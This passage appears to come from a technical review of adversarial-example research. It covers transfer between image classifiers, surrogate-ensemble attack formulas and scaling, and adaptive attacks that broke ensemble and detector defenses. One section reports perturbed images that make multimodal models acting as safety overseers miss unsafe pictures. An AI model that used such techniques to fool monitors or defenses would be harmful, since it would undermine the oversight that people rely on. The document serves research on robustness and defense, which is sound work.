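In one set of measurements, a network's decision boundary in the adversarial direction was on average 1.64 from the image and 0.32 from another network's boundary. The gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63 when the other network had undergone adversarial training. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image even in random directions, so an attacker who goes slightly past the first boundary will usually cross the second.

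Some of the shared weakness comes from the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average 7 and used it to shift each digit toward the other class. This attack uses no model, yet it cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected neural network's from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The altered digits were still readable, though some showed faint traces of the other digit. A similar attack on Android malware detectors changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features on average, reducing a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

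The researchers then built a case in which transfer fails. They altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the pixel values had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. A linear model can't use this pattern because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the pixels together and learns to rely on it. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, small perturbations still fooled each model, but those that fooled one did not fool the other.

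This helps an ensemble only partly, because an attacker could fool both models by adding the two perturbations together. When the perturbations change different pixels, the combination needs no higher a per-pixel limit than the larger of the two.

There is little evidence that the shared space exists beyond small images. For each of three CIFAR-10 photographs, *PubDef* (2023) examined 264 adversarial examples built on many source models. It found some evidence that these examples lay in a low-dimensional space when the source models were adversarially trained.

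### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that models share adversarial examples because they learn the same real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it correlates with the correct label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. An animal's ears might give a robust feature, and a faint texture that people never notice might give a non-robust one.

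The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from. For each training image, the researchers chose a class and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

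"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes training a network only on images that had been adversarially perturbed toward a new class and relabeled as that class, then testing it on ordinary images with correct labels. When the new classes were chosen at random, the network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and ordinary training gives 95.3%. In a harder version, every image of one class got the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like might call every dog in the test a cat. The network still scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% in the harder version, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. The only useful signal in the training images was the perturbation, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

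On this account, adversarial examples transfer because accurate models trained on similar data pick up the same faint patterns. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images from the harder version, which were made with ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the account, though it is a correlation across only five designs.

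If this account is correct, adding more accurate models to an ensemble will not help much, because training for accuracy leads them to the shared patterns. The remedy would be to change what each member learns. Ilyas and colleagues filtered the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model used, and found that ordinary training on these images produced considerable robustness.

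Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example exploits non-robust features, and they cited perturbations by Preetum Nakkiran that did not transfer and from which a new model learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific to one model's weights. The small hole that Liu and colleagues saw in VGG-16's region for the anemone fish looks like one, since the other networks lacked it. Voting should work well against bugs and poorly against non-robust features, so an ensemble's robustness depends heavily on the proportion of each, though an attacker who can choose will use the kind that transfers.

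### Tests and rival explanations since 2024

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical image collections and concluded that such features are common there too, so the result is not limited to everyday photographs.

Adversarial training should discourage models from using non-robust features and so reduce transfer between them, but Awad and colleagues found strong transfer between adversarially trained models. They estimated how much each part of an image contributed to a model's answer and found that adversarially trained models tended to rely on the same meaningful regions, while ordinary models relied on small, localised patches that varied more from model to model. This suggests that adversarially trained models no longer share faint patterns but still share visible ones, which a perturbation budget of 16/255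 is probably large enough to damage. If so, an ensemble of these models would still have a common weakness.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes these shared failures to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has internal dimensions. The features then overlap, so changing one disturbs others. The paper argues that correlations in the data lead different networks to similar overlaps, so one perturbation can exploit them all. In a constructed task where the correct class was the one whose features had the larger sum, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once superposition was removed. This is good evidence that superposition caused the vulnerability in that task, but large image models may be vulnerable for other reasons too.

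*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but arrange their internal representations differently. Any change to the input changes both outputs identically, but a change designed for one network's internal representations usually fails when applied to the other's. Ensemble members with very different internal representations can therefore still fail on the same inputs, because only differences in the functions they compute hinder an attacker who controls just the input.

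*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between programs that detect faked images depended strongly on how the two detectors were related. Under one attack the main factor was a shared backbone (the underlying network design), while under another it was shared pretraining and training data. The researchers did not measure gradients or internal representations, so their findings do not settle which explanation of transfer is right. They do mean that a pair of models can look independent under one attack and closely related under another, so a defender who picks ensemble members for their low transfer rates under a single attack may choose models that fail together under a different one.

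## Attacks optimized against several models at once

Most of the attacks described so far used a single surrogate. An attacker with several surrogates can search for one change that fools all of them. An input that fools several models is more likely to fool another.

A simple calculation shows why an altered image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. Suppose the image fools a fraction q of all the models anyone might train for a task, and the attacker, knowing nothing about q, treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Before any test, the chance that the image fools a randomly chosen model is 1/2. If it fools one such model, the chance that it fools the next is 2/3, and if it fools the first four, the chance is 5/6.

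Fooling several models is weaker evidence of transfer when the attacker optimized the image against those models than when a finished image is tested on models chosen at random. The search may find a separate quirk of each surrogate model and add the perturbations together, in which case success against four surrogates is hardly evidence about a fifth model. Adding surrogates makes this harder because the perturbations for all the separate quirks must fit within one budget, whereas a weakness shared by every model uses part of that budget only once.

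### Combining the surrogates

In the 2016 ImageNet study, Liu and colleagues wrote the search over several networks as a minimization. For a targeted attack, the attacker looks for the image x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

−log( α₁p₁(x′) + α₂p₂(x′) + … + αₖpₖ(x′) ) + λ·d(x, x′)

Here pᵢ(x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the attacker's chosen label, the weights α add up to 1, d measures the distance from the original image x, and λ sets how much that distance counts. Liu and colleagues weighted all surrogates equally, set λ to 0, and controlled the distortion through the size of the search steps instead.

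Averaging the surrogates' probabilities can give too little weight to a surrogate that the attack has not yet fooled. Suppose one surrogate already gives the chosen label 98% and another gives it 0.1%. The average is 49%, so the loss term, −log(0.49), is only about 0.7, and the gradient gives the second surrogate about a thousandth of the total weight. If the attacker instead averages the two losses, −log pᵢ, the result is about 3.5 and both surrogates have equal weight, so the search keeps trying to raise the second one's probability. Attackers can also average the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. This is equivalent to multiplying the surrogates' probabilities for each label and rescaling, so a label's combined probability can be close to zero if even one surrogate gives it almost none.

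Later attacks also adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that monitors how much each surrogate's gradient contributes and another that sets the weights by reinforcement learning. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) sets them by querying the target itself. Against one target, this raised targeted success to 96% after 50 queries, a gain of 78% over the first query, which used equal weights. The attack succeeded more often with 10 surrogates than with 4, and more often still with 20.

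### Leaving one network out

Liu and colleagues tested transfer by building adversarial examples on four of their five networks and trying them on the fifth, holding out each network in turn. The table compares each result with the best result from a single surrogate against the same network. For targeted attacks, it reports the share of images the network gave the attacker's label, and for untargeted attacks, the network's remaining accuracy.

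| Network left out | Targeted, best single surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates | Untargeted accuracy, best single surrogate | Untargeted accuracy, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% | 19% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 13% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% | 17% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 19% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 5% | 5% |

Targeted examples almost never transferred when optimized against one model, but often did when optimized against several. Their root mean square distortion also rose from 23 to about 30, but extra distortion had not helped the single-surrogate examples transfer. The untargeted examples also transferred better, and with less distortion, about 17. Even that exceeds a limit of 16 out of 255 per pixel, so none of these images would meet the budgets now in use.

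Targeted examples transferred most often to the three ResNets, probably because the four surrogates always included the other two ResNets. They transferred least often to GoogLeNet, which had no similar model among its surrogates.

Liu and colleagues didn't test a majority vote, but their results give a minimum for how often one would have failed. On the 100 images built without ResNet-152, the five networks gave the attacker's label 357 times. An image contributes at most two of these votes if the attacker lacks a majority and at most five otherwise, so the attacker must have had a majority on at least 53 images. The same calculation gives at least 36 images for the set built without VGG-16 and at least 63 for the set built without ResNet-50. With one surrogate, the attacker could have had a majority on at most four. On the untargeted examples, the majority was never right, since the four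 surrogates misclassified every image. The attacker had access to four of the five voting networks, which is a strong advantage but a realistic one when a defender combines public models.

The surrogates themselves gave the attacker's label on 63% to 99% of the targeted images. The researchers attribute the misses to the objective, which rewards a high average and doesn't require the attack to fool any particular network.

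The successful attacks took 100 steps, but targeted attacks that took a single step along the gradient did no better with several surrogates than with one. Liu and colleagues suggested that the ensemble's gradient is almost at right angles to each network's own, which overstates the problem. The average of four perpendicular gradients of equal length lies at 60° to each, so a step along it makes half as much progress against each network as a step of the same size along that network's own gradient.

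They also plotted the networks' predictions around one photograph, in the direction of a targeted perturbation built from four surrogate networks without ResNet-101. The regions where the surrogates gave the attacker's label lined up well. ResNet-101's region had nearly the same centre but was much smaller. An attacker who aims for the middle of the surrogates' shared region therefore has the best chance of getting the same label from an unknown network.

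Targeted examples built on four networks also transferred better to Clarifai, the commercial image-labelling service, than those built on VGG-16 alone. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the picture to 76% of the four-network examples and 57% of the VGG-16 examples, and labels close to the attacker's target to 18% and 2%, respectively. The labels were judged by eye, which is rough, but that can't explain a ninefold difference. One photograph of a pug, altered to be labelled "sea lion", was labelled "sea seal" and "ocean".

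### How success grows with the number of surrogates

A different team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, varied the number of surrogates from 1 to 64. They chose the surrogates at random from 64 public image classifiers and averaged their losses. The attack was targeted, with a budget of 8/255, and the researchers tested it on seven other networks. Over this range the success rate followed

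success rate = a · log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates, a depends on the design of the target, and C varies with the target and the attacker's label. Each doubling therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 gains no more than going from one to two. The fit is approximate, with a typical error of five or six points. It also can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate stops at 100%. Untargeted attacks reached that ceiling so easily that the team had to cut the budget to 2/255 to see any trend.

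Averaging many gradients worked badly because the gradients of ordinary networks point in nearly random directions and largely cancel. The clear trend appeared only with search methods that reduce this conflict. With these methods, large sets of ordinary surrogates also raised success against defended targets. The increase was more than 20% for two networks with early forms of adversarial training and more than 30% for DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it.

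Zou and colleagues compared seven untargeted attacks with four, six and eight surrogates and a budget of 8/255. They tested the attacks on 17 target models, nine vision transformers and eight convolutional networks. The table shows the average success rate of four of the attacks.

| Attack | 4 surrogates | 6 surrogates | 8 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 56% | 66.4% | 72.0% |
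| Use saved copies from training | 64% | 75.9% | 88.2% |
| Set the weights by reinforcement learning | 75% | 85.3% | 90.1% |
| Zou and colleagues' method | 80% | 90.4% | 95.2% |

All the attacks improved each time more networks were added. The attack that uses saved copies of each network from different points in its training is the most informative, because Zou and colleagues kept the total at 28 copies. Its success rose from 64% to 88% when those copies came from eight separately trained networks instead of four, so the gain came from the additional networks.

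The growth is a little exaggerated because one of the eight surrogates was also a target, and others were smaller or larger versions of targets. For example, the surrogate DenseNet-121 is a smaller version of the targets DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201.

### Perturbed images and frontier multimodal models

Multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images, are harder to attack because their developers train them on far more varied data than ImageNet. The 2024 scaling study optimized images against 12 public surrogates and tested them on nine multimodal models. An attack counted as a success if the model's description of the image mentioned the attacker's chosen object. Against GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the attack succeeded on 22% to 58% of images at a budget of 8/255, depending on the object, and on 52% to 99% at 16/255. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was somewhat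 harder to fool, at 42% to 91% with the larger budget. The abstract's figure of over 90% success against GPT-4o holds for only three of the five objects, and only at 16/255.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested their attack on models including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They altered each picture so that a model would describe it as it would a second, unrelated picture. A language model then compared the attacked model's descriptions of the two pictures, and a similarity above 0.5 counted as success. With three surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on average 77.1% of the time across ten frontier commercial models, with rates from 62.3% to 85.7%. The average was 81.7% across 14 other widely used models, although the rate was only 49.2% on one of them, Seed 2.0.

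More surrogates helped here too, up to a point. On six of the commercial models, the average was 60.0% with one surrogate, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. The fourth had the same design as one of the first three but different training data, so it probably added little that was new. The search method mattered at least as much as the number of surrogates. An older attack using the same three surrogates averaged 46.2% on those six models, less than the new attack did with one.

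Nie and colleagues also tested the attack on tasks other than describing pictures. When they asked the six models questions about altered pictures, average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. They then asked two models to judge whether pictures were unsafe, as an overseer would. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 65.7% before and 1.0% after.

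These rates also limit how well a panel of the ten models could have resisted the attack. If all ten saw the same images, at least 54% of the images must have misled six or more models, so a majority vote would have given the attacker's answer more often than not. A panel that rejects an input when any one member disagrees might have caught many more, because the averages don't show whether any image fooled all ten. At 8/255, the average on the six commercial models was only 47.7%, so the rates there don't imply any minimum share of images that misled a majority.

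The larger budget also raises doubt about whether the results are still adversarial examples, which must leave the correct answer unchanged. The 2024 researchers noticed that their perturbations looked more and more like the chosen object as they added surrogates. They write that at 16/255 or more, the original picture has almost no effect and the attack becomes a way of generating an image. Their measure counts a description as a success even if it also mentions what the original picture shows, so some of the models may have reported something faintly visible. Experiments on people would be needed to show whether the faint object sways them too.

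### Why returns diminish

The 2024 team also offered a theory that treats the surrogates as a sample from a population of models, much as training images are a sample of all images. The attacker finds the perturbation that works best against the sample, while the ideal perturbation would work best against the whole population. If the surrogates are drawn independently, the gap in loss between the two perturbations shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of surrogates. Once the gap is small, adding surrogates helps little, even if the ideal perturbation still fails against many models.

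The theory shouldn't be taken as an explanation of the measurements. The researchers acknowledge that their networks, all trained on ImageNet, are not independent draws, and that the theorem doesn't directly relate to their measurements. The formula also gives implausible numbers. For the loss they used, it puts the gap at about D/(2T), where D is the number of input values and T is the number of surrogates. With a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and 64 surrogates, the gap would be 1,176, but the measured losses lay between 0 and 10.

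The linear toy model used earlier for averaging gives a more usable estimate. Suppose the n surrogates and the target are all linear classifiers that an attacker holding their weights could fool at distance m, and the cosine between any two of their weight vectors is ρ. The attacker moves the image directly against the average of the surrogates' weight vectors. The target then fails at distance

(m/ρ) × √( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n )

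With ρ at 0.02, the value used earlier for Liu and colleagues' networks, this is 50m for one surrogate, 25.7m for four, 14.3m for 16 and 9.4m for 64, and it never falls below 7.1m. Most of the benefit comes by about n = 1/ρ, which here is 50 surrogates. By then the differences between individual surrogates have mostly cancelled out, and the average points along the direction all the models share.

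### What this means for a defender who adds models

That formula does not depend on the number of models in the target system. If a defender averages the scores of 100 such classifiers or takes a majority vote, each member fails at the same distance, and so does the combination. Adding members does help against an attacker who holds all their weights, because it raises the distance that attacker needs from m towards 7.1m. But 7.1m is also enough for an attacker with many surrogates and no access to the system, so adding members alone gives limited protection in the toy model. Real members differ in how easily they fail, so voting can help somewhat more in practice.

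The compute required also favors the attacker. Each surrogate adds about one gradient calculation to each step of the search, so 64 surrogates take roughly 64 times as much compute as one. With four surrogates, Zou and colleagues' attack took less than a second per image on a single graphics card. Christiano wanted each round to double the attacker's work, and merely adding similar models to the defense falls far short of that.

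A defender who adds a public model to an ensemble also gives the attacker another surrogate. The new model helps most if it differs from every model the attacker has, but the attacker can respond by finding a similar one.

### Where these attacks fall short

These attacks succeed less often against private systems than public ones. With four surrogates and a budget of 8/255, Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded about 80% of the time against their public test networks. On the image-recognition services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu, it removed the correct label from first place 60%, 56% and 68% of the time. The figures for these services are rough because each was tested on 100 images and their labels don't match ImageNet's exactly.

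Success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker can change the image. On the six commercial models, Nie and colleagues' average success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Making a model misdescribe a picture is also easier than some other goals. Nie and colleagues cite a 2025 study that failed to find images that make multiple vision-language models comply with harmful requests.

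These attacks transfer less well to a target whose architecture is unlike any surrogate's. Using a weaker basic search, Zou and colleagues' method fooled convolutional targets 41.8% of the time but transformers only 13.4% when all the surrogates were convolutional. When all were transformers, it fooled transformers 41.1% of the time and convolutional networks 26.6%. An attacker can quickly close the gap by mixing the two types. Starting from one convolutional surrogate and one transformer, adding a second convolutional network raised success on convolutional targets from 22.0% to 43.3%, and on transformers only from 20.8% to 28.4%. Adding a second transformer then raised success on transformers to 46.7%. An ensemble of both designs would have resisted an attacker with only convolutional surrogates fairly well, but would have been much less effective once the attacker added one or two small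 transformers.

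## Attacks on defenses that combine several models or detectors

An attacker with full access to the combined system can search for adversarial examples against it directly, without relying on transfer. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this to their ensemble of twelve digit-recognition networks, it misclassified about 90% of the examples, no better than a single network.

Adversarial training made a large difference. A bigger network of the same type misread only 17.9% of the altered digits after this training. The attack was the same one-step method that had produced the network's training examples, and a longer search would probably have found more mistakes.

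The attacker in this test could change every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. Changes that large fool almost any ordinary network, so the test couldn't show whether the ensemble was slightly harder to fool. A more sensitive test measures the smallest change that fools the network, with and without the defense. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) did this for three defenses that combine several parts.

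### Turning a combined defense into one function

The attacker first writes everything between the input and the final answer as a single function F, including any preprocessing, every member and the aggregation rule. The attacker then needs a loss, a number that measures how far F is from making the desired mistake. He and colleagues minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y)

Like Liu and colleagues' loss for several surrogates, this loss has one term for distance and one for success. The penalty J shrinks as F gets closer to the mistake defined by the label y, and c sets the penalty's weight. The attacker follows the gradient of this loss in small steps. When the perturbation budget is fixed, the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which drops the distance term and instead trims the total change to fit the budget after every step.

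How hard it is to attack an ensemble depends on how it combines its members' outputs. Averaging is smooth, so the attacker can compute gradients through it directly. A majority vote has no useful gradient because its output changes only when a member changes its vote, so the attacker replaces it with a smooth function, such as the average of the members' probabilities or the sum of their losses. If the system rejects suspicious inputs, the attacker can treat "rejected" as an extra label and search for an image that the system accepts but misclassifies.

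Two other obstacles have standard solutions. If the defense rounds its input, small changes don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. The attacker then runs the real defense to get its output but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defense is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defenses they studied using only well-known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. They stress that an attack's loss should be consistent, meaning that a better value always means a stronger attack. The average of three voting models' probabilities isn't consistent, because an attacker can improve it by making one fooled model more confident without fooling the second model needed to win the vote.

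### Three combined defenses and the distortion they required

He and colleagues took 100 random test images from each dataset and kept those that the classifier got right. They measured distortion as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For comparison, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried against all three combinations, at the following average distortions:

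| Defense | Images | No defense | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists and a generalist | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three joined detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing, a defense by Xu, Evans and Qi, is based on the observation that slightly degrading an ordinary image seldom changes its label, while degrading an adversarial one often does. The system classifies three versions of each image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. It flags the image if the label probabilities for any two versions differ by more than a threshold. The two methods should complement each other because reducing the colour levels erases small changes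 to many pixels and smoothing erases large changes to a few. Against attackers who ignored the defense, Xu and colleagues reported 99.74% accuracy on an even mix of ordinary and adversarial images.

He and colleagues ran the search on the original and smoothed versions together, weighting their gradients equally. They left the colour-reduced version out of the gradient calculation, because rounding destroys its gradient, but kept only images that passed the full check.

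Smoothing contributed very little. Attackers needed an average distortion of 1.29 against the filter that Xu and colleagues had found most accurate on MNIST, slightly below the 1.38 needed with no defense, and only 0.61 against a larger filter. Most of the gain came from reducing the digits to pure black and white. Most pixels in these images are already nearly black or white, so the attacker must push a pixel about halfway across the range before the rounding flips it. A perturbation of length 3.86 is enough to flip about 60 of the image's 784 pixels.

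On CIFAR-10, the combination oddly took less distortion to beat than colour reduction alone. To pass the combination's check, an altered image must get similar probabilities in all three versions, so an image that the classifier misreads in its original version will usually be misread in its colour-reduced version too. The smallest change that beats the combination therefore can't be much smaller than the smallest that beats colour reduction. The likely explanation is that the attack on colour reduction alone was poor. It searched on a network without the rounding and relied on chance to find images that still worked after rounding. All the distortions in the table are upper bounds that a better search could lower, so comparisons between defenses partly reflect how good each search was.

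He and colleagues call a distance of 4.76 on MNIST "still very small". That is generous, because an unaltered 4 and 9 in that dataset can be only 2.83 apart. But distance alone doesn't show whether the digits are still readable. The changes of 0.25 per pixel that Goodfellow and colleagues used can add up to a distance of 7, and people read those digits without difficulty.

The second defense, by Abbasi and Gagné, combines classifiers trained on different sets of labels. For each of the ten digits, they listed the digits that its adversarial examples are most often mistaken for. They trained one specialist on those digits and another on the rest, for twenty specialists in total, and added a generalist trained on all ten digits. If the generalist and every specialist that covers a digit agree on it, the system returns that digit. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and a low share of votes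 for the winner signals an adversarial example. Abbasi and Gagné hoped that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once.

Each digit belongs to exactly one specialist in each of the ten pairs, so the attacker has to fool ten specialists and the generalist. He and colleagues minimized the sum of the losses of those eleven networks. All eleven classified every altered image as the attacker's chosen digit, so the system gave each image its highest possible confidence.

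They report that fooling the specialists took 81% more distortion than fooling an ordinary classifier. The comparison seems to favour the defense, because the attack on the specialists was targeted (distortion of 2.50) and the attack on the undefended network was untargeted (1.38). Reaching one particular wrong digit usually takes a larger change than reaching the nearest one. For the 33 images whose target was a digit that the original is often confused with, the average distortion was 1.86, or 35% above the baseline, which is probably closer to what the ensemble itself added.

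### Joining detectors that no one designed to work together

For the third test, He and colleagues combined three published detectors of adversarial examples. The detector by Gong and colleagues is a separate classifier trained to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. The detector by Metzen and colleagues is trained for the same task, but on the inner-layer values of the protected network. The detector by Feinman and colleagues estimates how typical an image's final-layer values are. The system rejected an image if any of the three classified it as adversarial.

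To write this as one function, let Dⱼ(x) be the output of detector j, which is positive when it objects, and let D(x) be the largest of the three. The classifier gives each ordinary label i a score F(x)ᵢ. He and colleagues added an extra label, "adversarial", with the score

(D(x) + 1) × (the highest ordinary score).

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 5, for "cat". If D is 0.2, the extra label scores 6, so the system rejects the image. If D is −0.2, the extra label scores 4, so the system answers "cat". The construction works whenever the highest ordinary score is positive. It turns three detectors and a classifier into one ordinary classifier with eleven labels, to which any existing attack can be applied.

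This attack needed a distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the unprotected network. To see why combining the three detectors added so little, He and colleagues built examples against each one separately and tried them on the other two. The table shows how often the examples got past each detector.

| Built to evade | Evades Gong | Evades Metzen | Evades Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
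| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

An attacker who considered only the Metzen detector would have evaded all three on at least 43% of images, because 51% got past the Gong detector and the Feinman detector stopped at most 8%. Adding the Feinman detector to either of the others helped very little. The Gong and Metzen detectors each caught many of the examples that the other missed, so combining them would have been worthwhile if transfer were the only attack available. However, the joint search evaded all three detectors every time.

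### Attacking the average of a majority vote

EMPIR, a defense by Sen and colleagues, combines three networks by majority vote. One uses ordinary numerical precision, and the other two store their weights and activations (the values passed between layers) in two or four bits. The designers hoped that networks that differed in precision would fail on different inputs. They tested the ensemble with standard gradient attacks, which reduced its accuracy to 13.5% when each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

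Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. They knew that this loss was not consistent, for the reason given earlier, and planned to improve it if the attack failed. The attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The defense's designers had measured higher accuracy at a budget three times as large, so their search must have stopped well short of the worst case. Two more of the thirteen broken defenses were ensembles, one trained for diversity and the other based on error-correcting codes.

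### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed a defense that builds an ensemble from a single network. The defense makes four copies of the image at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to each, and feeds the network all four stacked together. It then combines predictions taken from many of the network's layers.

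Combining the layers' predictions by vote seemed promising because an attack that fooled one layer often did not fool the others. When the researchers altered an image of a dog so that the final layer classified it as a car, classifiers trained on the middle layers still mostly classified it as a dog. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on late ones. This is again only evidence that attacks failed to transfer, since each was optimized against a single layer.

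To combine the predictions, the researchers designed a rule called CrossMax, which keeps one overconfident predictor from deciding the result. It has three steps:

1. Subtract each predictor's highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite label gets 0.
2. For each label, subtract the highest value any predictor now gives it.
3. For each label, take the median or the third-highest of the remaining values, and return the label with the best result.

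Suppose two predictors score "cat" 2 and "dog" 0, while a third scores "cat" 0 and "dog" 20. Averaging the scores gives "dog". After the first step, the scores for "cat" are 0, 0 and −20, and those for "dog" are −2, −2 and 0. The second step changes nothing here. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax picks "cat".

Under AutoAttack, a combination of three such networks kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The best CIFAR-100 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had 42.67%. The researchers also showed that attacks on their model produced recognisable pictures of the target class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce noise. They took this as a sign of real robustness.

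Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that AutoAttack had failed because the defense masked its gradients. They plotted the loss around an image and saw sharp spikes, which mostly vanished when they fixed the defense's random choices or averaged over them. They also tested the attack used by the defense's designers on an easier problem, retraining the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find all of these examples, but the designers' attack found only 60%.

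The evaluators trained the defense with its authors' released code and attacked it at 8/255 in stages. Their accuracy figures, from 100 test images, were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, transferred to the defense | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
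| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second, similar attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the search for adversarial examples. The evaluators replaced it with a plain average, built adversarial examples on that simplified copy, and tested them on the real defense. The attack on EMPIR had worked the same way. CrossMax made adversarial examples hard to find but did not remove most of them, and those built on the simplified copy transferred very well to the real defense.

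The first version of the evaluation, in November 2024, wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Its attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the perturbation budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the perturbations could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. The evaluators acknowledged the mistake, corrected the attack, and added results from a second group that had been testing the defense independently. The figures in the table come from this revised evaluation.

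Fort also defends the method in his note. He reports a preliminary result for a stronger version of the model that used all 54 layers, which kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own attack at the correct budget. This doesn't really conflict with the evaluators' 13.6%, because the models differ and a defender's own attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. He adds that some of the successful attacks also swayed people. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of labels, and most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. If attacks often had this effect, some of the lost accuracy would reflect images whose content really had changed. But two chosen images and a restricted list of answers are weak evidence, and the evaluators found that some of their perturbations were recognisable and others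 were not.

### Whether the extra distortion counts as a gain

These combinations did make the attacker change the images more. Compared with no defense, the required distortion rose by a factor of 1.6 for the joined detectors and 3.4 for feature squeezing on MNIST. An attacker whose budget fell between the distortions needed without and with the defense would sometimes have failed. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that averaging ten separately trained networks gave higher robust accuracy than a single network at every budget.

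But the gain from combining is smaller than those factors suggest. Most of the feature-squeezing gain came from colour reduction, which alone raised the distortion to 3.86. Adding the rest raised it by only another 23%. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's test, the accuracy of the ensemble of ten still fell to about 0% at 8/255, the usual budget for such images. Running ten networks takes ten times as much computation, and it only moved the point of failure to a slightly larger budget.

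The linear toy model predicts gains of this kind. If the eleven networks in the specialists defense had weight vectors at right angles, the required distance would rise by a factor of only √11, or 3.3. The largest increase that He and colleagues found was a factor of 1.8, so the networks were not fully independent. The computation needed for the search grew only in proportion to the number of members, as it does with extra surrogates. Combining networks therefore gave some protection against small perturbations but almost none of the growth in search difficulty that Christiano wanted.

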